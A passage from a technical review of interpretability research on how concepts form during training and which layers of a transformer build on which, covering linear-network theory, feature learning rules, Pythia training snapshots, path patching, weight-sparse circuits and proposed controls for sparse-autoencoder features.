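never changes. (The T means that rows and columns swap places.) In the example, this difference is w2² − w1². For very small steps, a square grows by twice the weight times its change, which is 2 × 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.018 for w1 and 2 × 0.5 × 0.018 = 0.018 for w2, so the difference stays the same. If training also includes weight decay, the difference shrinks towards zero and the two layers end up equally strong. But in a plain stack, a layer has only its neighbours to match. A transformer layer writes to many readers at once, so the theorem gives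 no reason to expect it to match the next one in particular.

### Broad distinctions before fine ones

Linear networks are simple enough that one can work out the whole course of training. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) does this for a network with one hidden layer that receives an item's name and has to list the item's properties.

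A slightly expanded version of one of their examples has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). A singular value decomposition splits the table of items and properties into patterns, each of which links a contrast between items to a contrast between properties. Each pattern has a singular value s, which measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for.

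Let a be the strength with which the network has learned a pattern so far. If the starting weights are tiny and the inputs are uncorrelated, a grows at the rate

2a(s − a) / τ

where τ sets the unit of time. Growth is slow at first because a is small, then fast, then slow again as a approaches s. Without the hidden layer, the rate would be (s − a)/τ, which is fastest at the start. Going from a strength of ε to within ε of s takes about (τ/s) ln(s/ε) with the hidden layer and τ ln(s/ε) without it. With ε = 0.001, the four patterns take these times, in units of τ:

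| Pattern | Singular value | Time with hidden layer | Time without |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | 2.65 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

The network with a hidden layer learns to tell animals from plants well before it can tell a canary from a salmon, while the network without one learns everything at about the same time. Saxe and colleagues proved that broad distinctions have larger singular values whenever the data come from a certain kind of branching tree, so the order isn't specific to this example.

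The theory also predicts that once the network has learned the top two patterns but not the others, it will wrongly predict "can fly" for the salmon at a strength of 0.5, because half of the animals in its training data can fly. The canary-salmon pattern then contributes −0.5, which brings the prediction to 0. Children hold similar false beliefs for a time, such as that worms have bones.

Some categories are too faint to learn at all. Suppose a category has K_o items and K_f properties, in a world of N_o items and N_f properties. Its properties occur with probability p inside the category and q elsewhere. The network learns it only if

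(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f)

is greater than 1. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and a first factor of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties scores 1.26 and just passes.

Simulations of linear networks match these formulas closely. The evidence for nonlinear networks is much weaker and consists mainly of two similar plots of how internal representations separate during training.

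"Broad before fine" describes the order in which the network learns distinctions during training, not the layers where they end up. This network has only one hidden layer, which holds every distinction. Broad concepts need not sit in lower layers, and Almeida and colleagues most often found the narrower concept at the shallower depth. The theory also determines the hidden representation only up to a rotation, so "animal" could be represented by one neuron or by a mixture of all of them.

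### Which inputs a layer comes to emphasise

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed a rule for networks that do have nonlinear functions. They call it the neural feature ansatz, an ansatz being an educated guess at the form of an answer. Let W be a layer's weight matrix and let g list how much the network's output would change if each of the layer's inputs rose slightly. According to the ansatz, training makes

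W^T W proportional to the average of g g^T

over the training examples. Each number on the diagonal of the left side is the sum of the squared weights that leave one input, so it measures how strongly the layer emphasises that input. The matching number on the right is the average squared sensitivity of the output to it. In short, a layer amplifies whatever the output is most sensitive to.

In networks with five hidden layers trained on 121 tabular datasets, the two sides of the rule had a median correlation above 0.85. The rule also showed that a network meant to detect lipstick in photographs relied on the eyes. Its accuracy fell by 27.22% when every face was given the same eyes, but by only 3.66% when every face was given the same mouth.

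Some of the agreement is automatic, though. In these networks, the layer's input affects the output only through W, so g equals W^T d, where d lists how sensitive the output is to each neuron's total. The right side is therefore

W^T (average of d d^T) W

If all neurons mattered equally and independently, the bracket would be a multiple of the identity matrix, and the ansatz would hold for any weights, trained or not. A high correlation is therefore weaker evidence of learning than it seems. In one of the five-layer networks that Tansley and colleagues tested, the two sides already had a cosine similarity of 0.915 before training, compared with 1.000 afterwards.

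Tansley and colleagues also proved that in a linear network with L layers of equal strength, the right side of the formula must be raised to the power 1/L. For example, if three layers together amplify a direction eightfold, each one doubles it. The left side is then 2² = 4, which is the cube root of the right side, 8² = 64. For nonlinear networks, they found cases where no power works, such as the function ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2), which a network can compute with W equal to the identity matrix. The output often responds to both inputs at once, so g g^T has entries off the diagonal while W^T W has none. The mismatch is mild, since the cosine between the two sides is still about 0.97 with a power of 1/2.

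Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replaced the guess with something they could prove. When training with weight decay has fully converged, the pull of the data on each weight exactly balances the pull towards zero. With λ for the strength of the decay, h for the layer's input and e for the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, this means

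W = −(1/λ) × average of e h^T

This is again the product of downstream error and upstream activity, now averaged over the training set. Multiplying both sides by W^T gives a counterpart of the ansatz.

The theorem matched trained image classifiers better than the ansatz did in most layers. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also designed a task on which the two make different predictions. The network had to learn 0.02 x1 x2 + x3 x4, but nearly every training example was (1, 1, 0, 0), where the output responds only to x1 and x2. The network still needed large weights for x3 and x4 to get the rare examples right. The theorem's prediction had a cosine of 0.994 with the real W^T W, while the ansatz's prediction had a cosine of less than 0.068. However, the theorem describes only the end of training, and its prediction hardly correlates with the weights for most of the training before that.

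Both formulas take the layer's input, h, as given. In a transformer, h would be the residual stream, and the average would be the same whether layer 2 or layer 19 had written the useful part of it.

The ansatz does not require layers. Radhakrishnan and colleagues built it into kernel machines, an older method that predicts by comparing each new example with stored ones. They did this by alternating between fitting the machine and reweighting its inputs. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* describes how such machines learn arithmetic with remainders as networks sometimes do, failing on new examples for a long time before succeeding. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024), which studied this effect, notes that real networks typically match the ansatz closely but not perfectly. Since a method without layers can learn such features, the ansatz can explain little about how networks divide the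 work among their layers.

### Concepts from word statistics

The theories so far leave out what is special about language. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) starts from a table with a column for each context, which has a 1 for every word that ever follows that context in the training text and a 0 for every other word. It then subtracts each column's average from the entries in that column. With a vocabulary of ten words, a context that three of them can follow gets 0.7 for those three and −0.3 for the rest. The model is not given this table, but the paper's analysis implies that training arranges the vectors for words and contexts according to the table's singular value decomposition.

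They illustrate this with sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". The pattern with the largest singular value separates plants from animals, and the next one separates mammals from other animals. A single pattern often has no clear meaning, but combinations of the patterns' signs are meaningful. Contexts with a negative sign on one pattern are about animals, those with negative signs on two are about mammals, and those with negative signs on three are about cats and their relatives. By the same mathematics that Saxe and colleagues used, the network should learn the patterns with larger singular values first.

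To get these results, Zhao and Thrampoulidis assume that training can set the vector for each context to any value, so their theory does not model the layers that compute it. They also assume that the vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, whereas Gemma 2B has 2,048 dimensions and a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, ask why broad and narrow concepts form a tree inside language models. Their starting point is that words close together in WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific, tend to occur near each other in text. With P_ij for the probability that words i and j occur close together, and P_i and P_j for their separate probabilities, they measure this by

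M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½ (P_ij + P_i P_j))

which is 0 for words that meet as often as chance would suggest, 1 for words that meet three times as often, and −2 for words that never meet. In Wikipedia, the average of M falls off roughly as 1.967 × e^(−1.235 d), where d is the number of steps between two words in the tree. Each extra step leaves about 29% of the value.

Nava and Wyart prove from this alone what the main directions of the word vectors should be. For a symmetric tree, the leading direction has the same sign for every word, and the next main directions split the tree from the top down. Among organisms, for example, they separate plants from animals before they separate birds from fish or flowers from trees.

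Researchers tested this theory on thousands of 15-word trees. Word vectors calculated directly from the Wikipedia counts fit well, though this mainly checks the assumption about distance. The vectors Gemma 2B uses to score its output words also matched the theory far better than shuffled words did. They are a better test because the theory wasn't fitted to them.

The theory also reproduces a pattern that other researchers had explained as useful to the model. In Gemma, the step from "animal" to "bird" is nearly perpendicular to the "animal" direction, which would let a model change a representation from bird to fish without making it any less "animal". Vectors built only from the fitted co-occurrence formula show nearly the same right angles. The geometry alone is therefore no longer good evidence that it has a function in Gemma, though it may still have one.

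### Following concepts through training

These theories predict an order of learning, and researchers can look for it in real models because Pythia's developers published snapshots of their models from throughout training. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) does this with crosscoders that share one set of features across 32 snapshots of the same layer, instead of across layers like the crosscoders described earlier. A feature is absent from a snapshot if its output vector there has almost no length.

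Some features exist in the random network before training begins. They weaken around step 128, recover and then slowly fade. Most others begin to form around step 1,000. At about the same time, most features change direction so sharply that their new directions are almost perpendicular to the old ones. The joint computation that Kim and Lim measured in Pythia-1.4B also began to grow around step 1,000, about 2.1 billion tokens into training. This timing suggests that features and the dependence between layers arise together, though the two studies used different Pythia models.

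After forming, most features last for more than 60% of the snapshots. More complex features tend to peak later, but the correlation is modest. It was 0.31 in a sample of 100 features that a language model rated for complexity, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in when features peak.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) weights features by their estimated effect on the model's output instead of by their size. It compares Pythia-1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training. One feature for the word ending "-ans" has 53% of its effect at 1 billion tokens, 33% at 4 billion and 15% at 286 billion. Features for whole grammatical groups tend to replace early detectors for particular tokens. This is roughly the reverse of "broad before fine", but the theories concern distinctions of meaning between words, not detectors for word endings.

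Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, followed concepts such as "Newton's Laws Applications" through training, layers and model sizes. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the finished Pythia-12B, using 26,074 exam questions, and applied it to 25 snapshots from the model's training. Fewer than 3% of the concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps. The share fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, rose by 56 points over the next 10,000 steps, and ended above 99%.

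These curves probably show when features reach their final directions, not when the model first learns the concepts. Ge and colleagues found that features keep changing direction after step 1,000, so an autoencoder trained on the finished model can miss a concept that the model represented in another direction earlier in training. The sudden fall fits this explanation well, since a model seems unlikely to lose a third of its concepts and then relearn them. The autoencoder also keeps only the strongest feature for each question, so a concept whose feature ranks second counts as absent. Some physics and philosophy features are active from the first steps, when the network is still almost random and can't have learned any physics.

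The results for model size have a similar problem, because the measurement can't distinguish a missing concept from a poor match between models' activations. Only about 5% of the concepts were active in models with up to 160 million parameters, and about 95% were active at 410 million. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that smaller models lack the capacity for these concepts. But to compare models, they had to rotate each one's activations to match those of the largest, and by one of their two measures, the match also improves sharply at 410 million parameters. Ge and colleagues extracted many interpretable features from Pythia-160M, though it may still lack some of the exam subjects.

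All of these studies except *Crosscoding Through Time* date a feature from when it first appears, but a feature may be present long before the model uses it. To test for use, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, split the activations at each layer and snapshot into components, kept only some of them, and ran the rest of the model on the result. In seven models, preserving the model's predictions took substantially fewer components than reproducing the activations. Much of what an autoencoder finds at a given snapshot may therefore matter little to the output at that point.

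### From when to where

Few of these results show where in a network features form. The update rule, the convergence theorem and the word statistics would be the same whether each layer built on the one below, layers drew on distant ones, or several layers made a feature together. The same is true of the learning order that Saxe and colleagues derived, except that it requires at least one hidden layer.

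In a deep linear network whose layers are all equally strong, each layer contributes the same share to every distinction, like the three layers that each double a signal. All the layers amplify "animal" without any of them building it. This looks like the refinement account, but a linear network can't work any other way, because it can't compute an AND. When a feature requires a nonlinear combination of others, some layer has to compute it, and the theory of deep linear networks doesn't cover that step.

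The embedding is the only place where training clearly puts some concepts. In *Concept Formation and Alignment in Language Models*, Khatir and Reddy (2024) grouped the input vectors of two older transformers, ALBERT and T5, by closeness alone and found clusters that match categories such as names and places. These vectors exist before any layer has computed anything, so training can store concepts that belong to a single word in the embedding, and later layers can read them from the residual stream.

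Nava and Wyart repeated their test on one middle layer each of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and found the predicted tree only weakly, though still above chance. The middle layers may reorganise what the embedding supplies. But the test used single words without a sentence and covered only one layer per model, so it may have missed the layers where the tree is clearest.

Sawmya and colleagues report that in Pythia-12B, features from autoencoders trained on layers 0 and 2 are active in the early layers, almost inactive in the middle layers, and partly active again near the end, especially in the last layer. This return is surprising if each layer simply turns the previous layer's features into more abstract ones. A plausible reason, which they also mention, is that the first and last layers both deal with particular tokens. But the middle layers may still represent the same concepts along different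 directions, and Sawmya and colleagues didn't remove the returning features to test whether the model depends on them.

The best sign from training that one feature builds on another comes from induction features, which help a model continue repeated text such as "Aunt Sally". They usually rely on an earlier attention head that marks "Sally" as the word after "Aunt", so the model needs previous-token features first. In Pythia-6.9B, Ge and colleagues found that previous-token features form around training steps 1,000 to 5,000 and induction features mostly between 10,000 and 100,000. This order is what we would expect if training had to produce previous-token features first, although simpler features tend to form earlier anyway. Ge and colleagues read both kinds of feature from layer 16, so the timing doesn't show how many layers separate the head that marks "Sally" from the head that uses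 the mark.

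## Experiments that would support or refute the adjacent-layer account

The order in which features appear during training can't show which layers build on which. To find out, researchers have to break particular connections in a trained model, or stop them from forming, and see which concepts disappear. The accounts lead to different expectations:

| Account | Hide one earlier layer's output from the layer where a concept forms | Block an intermediate concept | Retrain with each layer unable to read the one before it |
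|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent layer | Large loss for the previous layer, small for the others | Later concept fails | Large cost |
| Distant layers | Large loss for one or a few much earlier layers | Later concept fails | Small cost |
| Attention from other words | Small loss for layers at the same word, large for the attention that brings the ingredient | Later concept fails if the block is at the other word | Small cost |
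| Several layers jointly | Moderate loss for each of several layers | Blocking one layer's share leaves the other shares intact | Small cost |
| Refinement | Small loss for every layer | Later concept mostly survives | Small cost |
| **Status** | **Run for whole layers and neurons; a proposal for named concepts** | **Run for a few examples** | **Proposal** |

No result in the table would refute the weakest version of the adjacent-layer account, in which a layer computes its features from whatever is in its input. This version could be wrong only in assuming that those inputs are features. That assumption would be less plausible if many concepts depended on a layer's input but not on any combination of features that researchers could find there, but a poor dictionary of features would give the same result.

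The stronger version, that the previous layer wrote most of the relevant input, would be false if hiding the previous layer typically removed less than half of what hiding all sources removes. Layer 20, for example, has 19 layers before it, so layer 19 would supply about 5% if they all contributed equally. A share of 20% would be about four times that, but it would still refute the claim.

The strongest version of the adjacent-layer account also claims that concepts are built from individual neurons in the previous layer. This version would be false if a typical concept needed hundreds of those neurons but only a few directions in the layer's activation space, even if that layer supplied most of the input.

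### Cutting one connection at a time

Deleting a layer hides its output from every later layer at once. Path patching hides it from only one of them. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain the method with a two-layer network that has a residual stream. With f0 and f1 for what the layers compute, the output is

f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x

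The input x appears four times because there are four routes from input to output. If we label each appearance separately, this becomes

f1(f0(x3) + x2) + f0(x1) + x0

Only x3 passes through f0 and then f1. If we replace x3 with a different input and keep the other three, f1 receives what f0 would have produced for the new input, while f0's direct contribution to the output stays the same.

The method can expose gaps in a plausible explanation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of how a small two-layer model continues repeated text, in which one head marks "Sally" as the word after "Aunt" and a later head attends to the marked word. This account scored 28.2% on a scale where 0% is no better than assuming the later heads don't matter. Adding routes through first-layer heads that attend to the current word raised the score to 48.6%.

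Here is an invented example of how path patching could test the adjacent-layer account. Suppose a "plural subject" feature in the MLP of layer 20 has a total input of 10 for "The parents" and 0 for "The parent". We run the model on both phrases. Then we run "The parents" again, but give that MLP what layer 19 wrote for "The parent". We repeat this for every other source and, ignoring normalisation, record how far the total falls. Each column shows what we might see if one account were right:

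| Source replaced (invented numbers) | Adjacent layer | Distant layer | Other words | Several layers | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 19 | 7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Layer 5 | 0.2 | 7 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.3 |
| The other 17 layers, added up | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 4 | 5.1 |
| Embedding | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Attention in layer 20 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0.3 |

Each column adds up to 10 because the total is a sum of what the sources wrote. A fall of 7 for layer 19 wouldn't prove that layer 19 built the feature, since it may have amplified something from layer 5. To test this, we could next remove layer 5's output from layer 19's input only. If most of the 7 disappears, we need to know what layer 5 had written. Layer 19 only amplified the feature if layer 5 had already written "plural subject", but if layer 5 had written just "plural", layer 19 combined it with "subject".

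We also need to know how much an arbitrary change of the same size would matter. A fair control would replace part of layer 19's output with an equally long difference between the activations for two unrelated phrases, rather than with the random directions that Kim and Lim used.

Csordás and colleagues have already made such cuts between whole layers. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of subtraction, with a variant that counts only effects on words the model generates later. Both studies measure how much a layer's entire output changes, so they don't show which concepts caused the change. Researchers could use existing methods to repeat the cuts for several hundred named concepts and plot the loss against distance.

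### Predicting the ingredients first

It is easy to explain a connection after seeing that it matters. A better test predicts a neuron's inputs from the weights and then checks whether they are enough. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, came closest to this in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models. For each neuron, they ranked every earlier neuron and attention output by

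relevance = (virtual weight)² × variance of the source's activation

where the activation is the one after normalisation. A source with a virtual weight of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2 has a relevance of 0.25 × 4 = 1. A source with a weight of 2 that hardly varies, with a standard deviation of 0.1, has a relevance of only 0.04.

The researchers then kept the highest-ranked sources and replaced all the others with their averages. Small sets of sources were enough to keep the neurons' activations close to normal. When they did this in every layer at once, so that errors could build up, perplexity hardly changed as long as they didn't replace too many sources. Neurons also depended more strongly on adjacent layers than on distant ones.

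This is the most direct evidence for the adjacent-layer account in language models. But depending *more* on a neighbour doesn't mean getting most of the input from it, and the neighbour may just be amplifying an older signal. The ranking also treats each source separately. If one source adds 3 whenever another subtracts 3, both get high relevance even though they contribute nothing together. The line-break detector in the tiny language model had two inputs that nearly cancelled.

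In another experiment, the weights predicted links over longer distances. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four language models judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, account for slightly more than half of the judgment. Using only the weights, they picked out neurons and other directions whose outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. They then changed the core's signal. Among the 81 that the core could influence, those whose input weights lined up better with the core's output responded more strongly (rank correlation 0.73).

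The example responding neurons are between 3 and 12 layers above the core. Other layers may carry part of the effect, but the alignment measures only the direct connection and still predicts how strongly a neuron responds, which suggests that direct long-range links matter. It does not predict the direction of the response.

In a stricter test, also still a proposal, researchers would choose a feature at layer 20 and predict its sources before looking at any activations. They would make one list of its most likely sources in layer 19 and another of the same length from layers 1 to 18, then write new sentences that contain those sources separately and together. If the layer-19 list predicts when the feature fires no better than the list from earlier layers, the weights give no reason to favour the adjacent layer.

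### Blocking an intermediate concept

If "Texas" is a step between "Dallas" and "Austin", blocking it should prevent "Austin" from forming. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features at several points in this chain, and the answers changed roughly as expected. A more precise experiment would block the effect of "Texas" only on the features that promote "Austin", leaving its other effects in place. If "Austin" still appeared, the model would have another route to the answer, such as a direct one from "Dallas".

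But it might use that other route only because "Texas" is missing. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing one attention layer during factual recall makes another layer contribute more. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation when individual attention heads were removed on ordinary text, though it was noisy and incomplete.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe three attention heads that help GPT-2 small write "Mary" after "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Removing all three lowers the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. The small drop therefore understates how much the three heads normally contribute.

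To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure each head's importance twice:

backup score = effect of removing the head after the main heads are gone − effect of removing it alone

A known backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. In controls that removed other sets of three heads and did similar damage, the known backups ranked no better than chance, so the score depends on which heads are missing and not just on how much damage their removal does.

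Ahmad and colleagues think that no backup needs to switch on. In their account, some neurons push against the core's signal all the time, and removing the signal merely releases the pressure. They varied the signal in steps, with λ = 1 for its normal value, 0 for no signal and −1 for the opposite one, and found that a neuron's contribution to the answer follows a straight line:

contribution = own part + γ × λ

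If a neuron's own part is 1 and γ is −3, it normally contributes −2 but contributes +1 when the signal is removed. It then seems to compensate for the missing signal, although its rule hasn't changed. Of the 81 neurons and directions, 68 reliably responded linearly, and 52 of those pushed against the core. A single on-or-off removal can't distinguish a fixed linear response from a true backup, so it makes sense to weaken "Texas" gradually and measure the whole response curve.

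Compensation could also bias comparisons between near and distant layers. Suppose layer 12 adds 5 to a feature's input in layer 20, and layer 15 reacts to layer 12 by subtracting 3. If we delete layer 12, the −3 disappears too, and the feature's input falls by only 2. If we remove layer 12's output only from layer 20's input, the feature's input falls by 5. When more layers lie between the source and the target, more of them can react this way, so deleting whole layers can make distant sources look weaker than they are. Path patching avoids this bias as long as we measure the feature where it forms. If we measure the model's final answer instead, later layers can still compensate.

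The number of components removed can also mislead. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that for 11 to 28% of predictions, removing a smaller set of components broke the prediction, but removing a larger set restored it.

### Changing which layers can read which

A more drastic test is to train a model in which some connections can't form. Removing the residual stream leaves each layer with only the output of the one below, as in InceptionV1. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) notes that with careful initialisation such models can be competitive, but that very deep ones remain hard to train. *Emergence of Frontier Superposition* (2026) describes a toy transformer that has to keep track of a growing set of items. In the version without normalisation, removing the residual path lowered accuracy from about 91% to 84.4%, because each step discarded older items.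 Poor results without a residual stream are weak evidence against the adjacent-layer account, because they may show only that such models are hard to train or have to copy old information forward.

The opposite change, letting each layer read every earlier layer except the one just before it, would be more informative. In the table, only the adjacent-layer account predicts that this would hurt performance. But the change also halves the longest possible chain of steps, since a signal in a 32-layer model could pass through at most 16 layers. A fair control would be a model with half as many layers and the same total number of weights, in which every layer can read all earlier layers. If the restricted model did about as well as the control, losing access to the previous layer would hardly matter.

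A gentler option is to let the model choose its sources. In the attention residuals that *DepthBench* tested, the input to each layer is a weighted mixture. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the formula, which for layer l amounts to

input = α0 × embedding + α1 × output of layer 1 + … + α(l−1) × output of layer l−1

The α values are positive and add up to 1. With 20 sources, equal weights would be 5% each, so an average of 60% for the layer just before would support the adjacent-layer account in this kind of model. Measuring these averages would take little compute, but a high α doesn't prove that the layer uses what it receives, and at the same α, an output vector with a larger norm contributes more. The test also needs the full version of the model. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a version that uses fewer resources but adds up the outputs of neighbouring layers before mixing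 them, making it unclear which of them a layer relies on.

The weakness of all these experiments is that they show what a network can do when retrained under new rules, which may not be what an ordinary transformer does.

### Models with few connections

The accounts can also be tested on models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks when everything outside the circuit was replaced with its average value.

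The circuit that closes a string with the matching quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. A node here is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another indicates whether it is single or double. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies its type from the second. The feature that determines the answer therefore comes from an earlier token and a much lower layer, which fits two of the rival accounts better than the adjacent-layer account.

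A circuit for nested lists needs 7 nodes and 4 connections. A head in layer 2 averages a signal for opening brackets over the text, and a head in layer 4 checks whether the average is high enough to call for two closing brackets. The full model also uses layer 3, which mostly amplifies layer 2's output. Gao and colleagues removed layer 3 from the circuit and scaled up layer 2's signal to compensate. Tracing the signal back only one layer from layer 4 would therefore have led to the amplifier in layer 3 instead of the source in layer 2.

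This circuit also passed a test on new inputs. It takes an average, so a very long list should dilute the signal, and the full model did fail on long nested lists. Ordinary models of similar ability failed too, which suggests they use a similar method. But the researchers chose the circuits they studied by hand for apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of work. Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues have begun to link sparse models to ordinary ones by training translations between their activations, but so far only for small models.

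A small circuit may still misrepresent the model it came from. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, from February 2026, Jacob Drori tried the pruning method on a nonsense task. After phrases like "when Rita went to the store," the correct next word is normally "she". Drori asked for circuits that instead produce "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. A model that predicts text well would not do this, yet pruning found circuits that did it with over 95% accuracy, using about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the real task.

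Drori found other discrepancies. In one model, a head attends strongly to the name, but after pruning it attends equally to every word. Some nodes also changed their meaning after pruning. In a task with two names, Drori pruned the same model 100 times using only examples in which the names had opposite genders. Many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right answer when the names had the same gender, although the full model got 81% of those cases right. These circuits had probably learned to choose the opposite of the second name's gender.

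These results count against the pruning method more than against sparse training. They also don't transfer directly to the circuits for quotation marks and brackets, because Drori set the removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages. This gave smaller circuits, which Drori later suspected were less faithful. Gao and colleagues had also checked that removing a circuit from the full model ruins the model's performance, although they agree that their tests don't fully establish faithfulness. One reader of Drori's post explained that pruning can go wrong because, with enough nodes to choose from, it can find a set where the effects of removing them cancel out. The reader suggested removing random or deliberately unhelpful subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes. A faithful circuit should still work after most of these removals.

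A proposed test of the adjacent-layer account would avoid task-specific pruning. Each neuron in a weight-sparse model reads only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so researchers could list which layers write to those coordinates and cut each connection in turn.

### Controls for the features themselves

All the tests on named concepts assume that the features are real. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe each feature, then scored how well the description predicted which words activate it. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. Random networks can pass on enough of the text's structure to produce features that are easy to describe.

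The trained and random networks did differ in how features changed with depth. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random ones they mostly stayed tied to one or a few. So the growing abstraction comes from training, although this result doesn't show which layers it builds on.

Some other measures distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for 175 features and found none in the untrained versions of two models and 11 in the untrained version of a third. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) reports that dictionaries trained on a small language model and on a random copy of it differed in geometry in all ten layers compared. An untrained network is therefore also a useful control for connections between layers. If a method finds as many "ingredients" in the previous layer of a random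 network as in that of a trained one, it is measuring the architecture or the text.

Another control is to shuffle each coordinate of the activations separately across inputs, so that each coordinate keeps its usual range of values but combinations of coordinates lose their meaning. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) uses this control when applying sparse autoencoders to a physics network. Standard quality scores didn't separate the real activations from the shuffled ones, so the paper also tests whether each feature has a causal effect and reappears when the autoencoder is retrained from a different starting point.

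Missing features are just as much of a problem as false ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder found only 7 to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, while reproducing 71% of the variation in the activations. The best type found 43%. If a concept has two ingredients, and a dictionary has an independent 8% chance of finding each of these three features, it will contain all three only about once in 2,000 cases. If the chance is 43%, it will contain all three about 8% of the time. Failing to find a concept's ingredients in the previous layer is therefore very weak evidence that they aren't there.

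Their test on real language models is less damaging than it looks. Autoencoders with some parts kept random, or close to random, scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. But one of these versions only had to keep each direction at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Training could then freely choose a perpendicular component up to 0.6 times as long as the whole direction, which leaves plenty of room for learning.

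Using several kinds of dictionary helps because they miss different things. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) built a model whose MLP outputs are sums of a few known vectors. Transcoders found vectors closer to the true ones than sparse autoencoders did, with an average cosine about 53% higher. The model may favour transcoders, since it was built from the kind of parts they are designed to find. It would be best to repeat the distance test's cuts with neurons, sparse autoencoders and per-layer transcoders. Cross-layer transcoders shouldn't be the only tool, because they can skip the intermediate steps that the test is meant to find.
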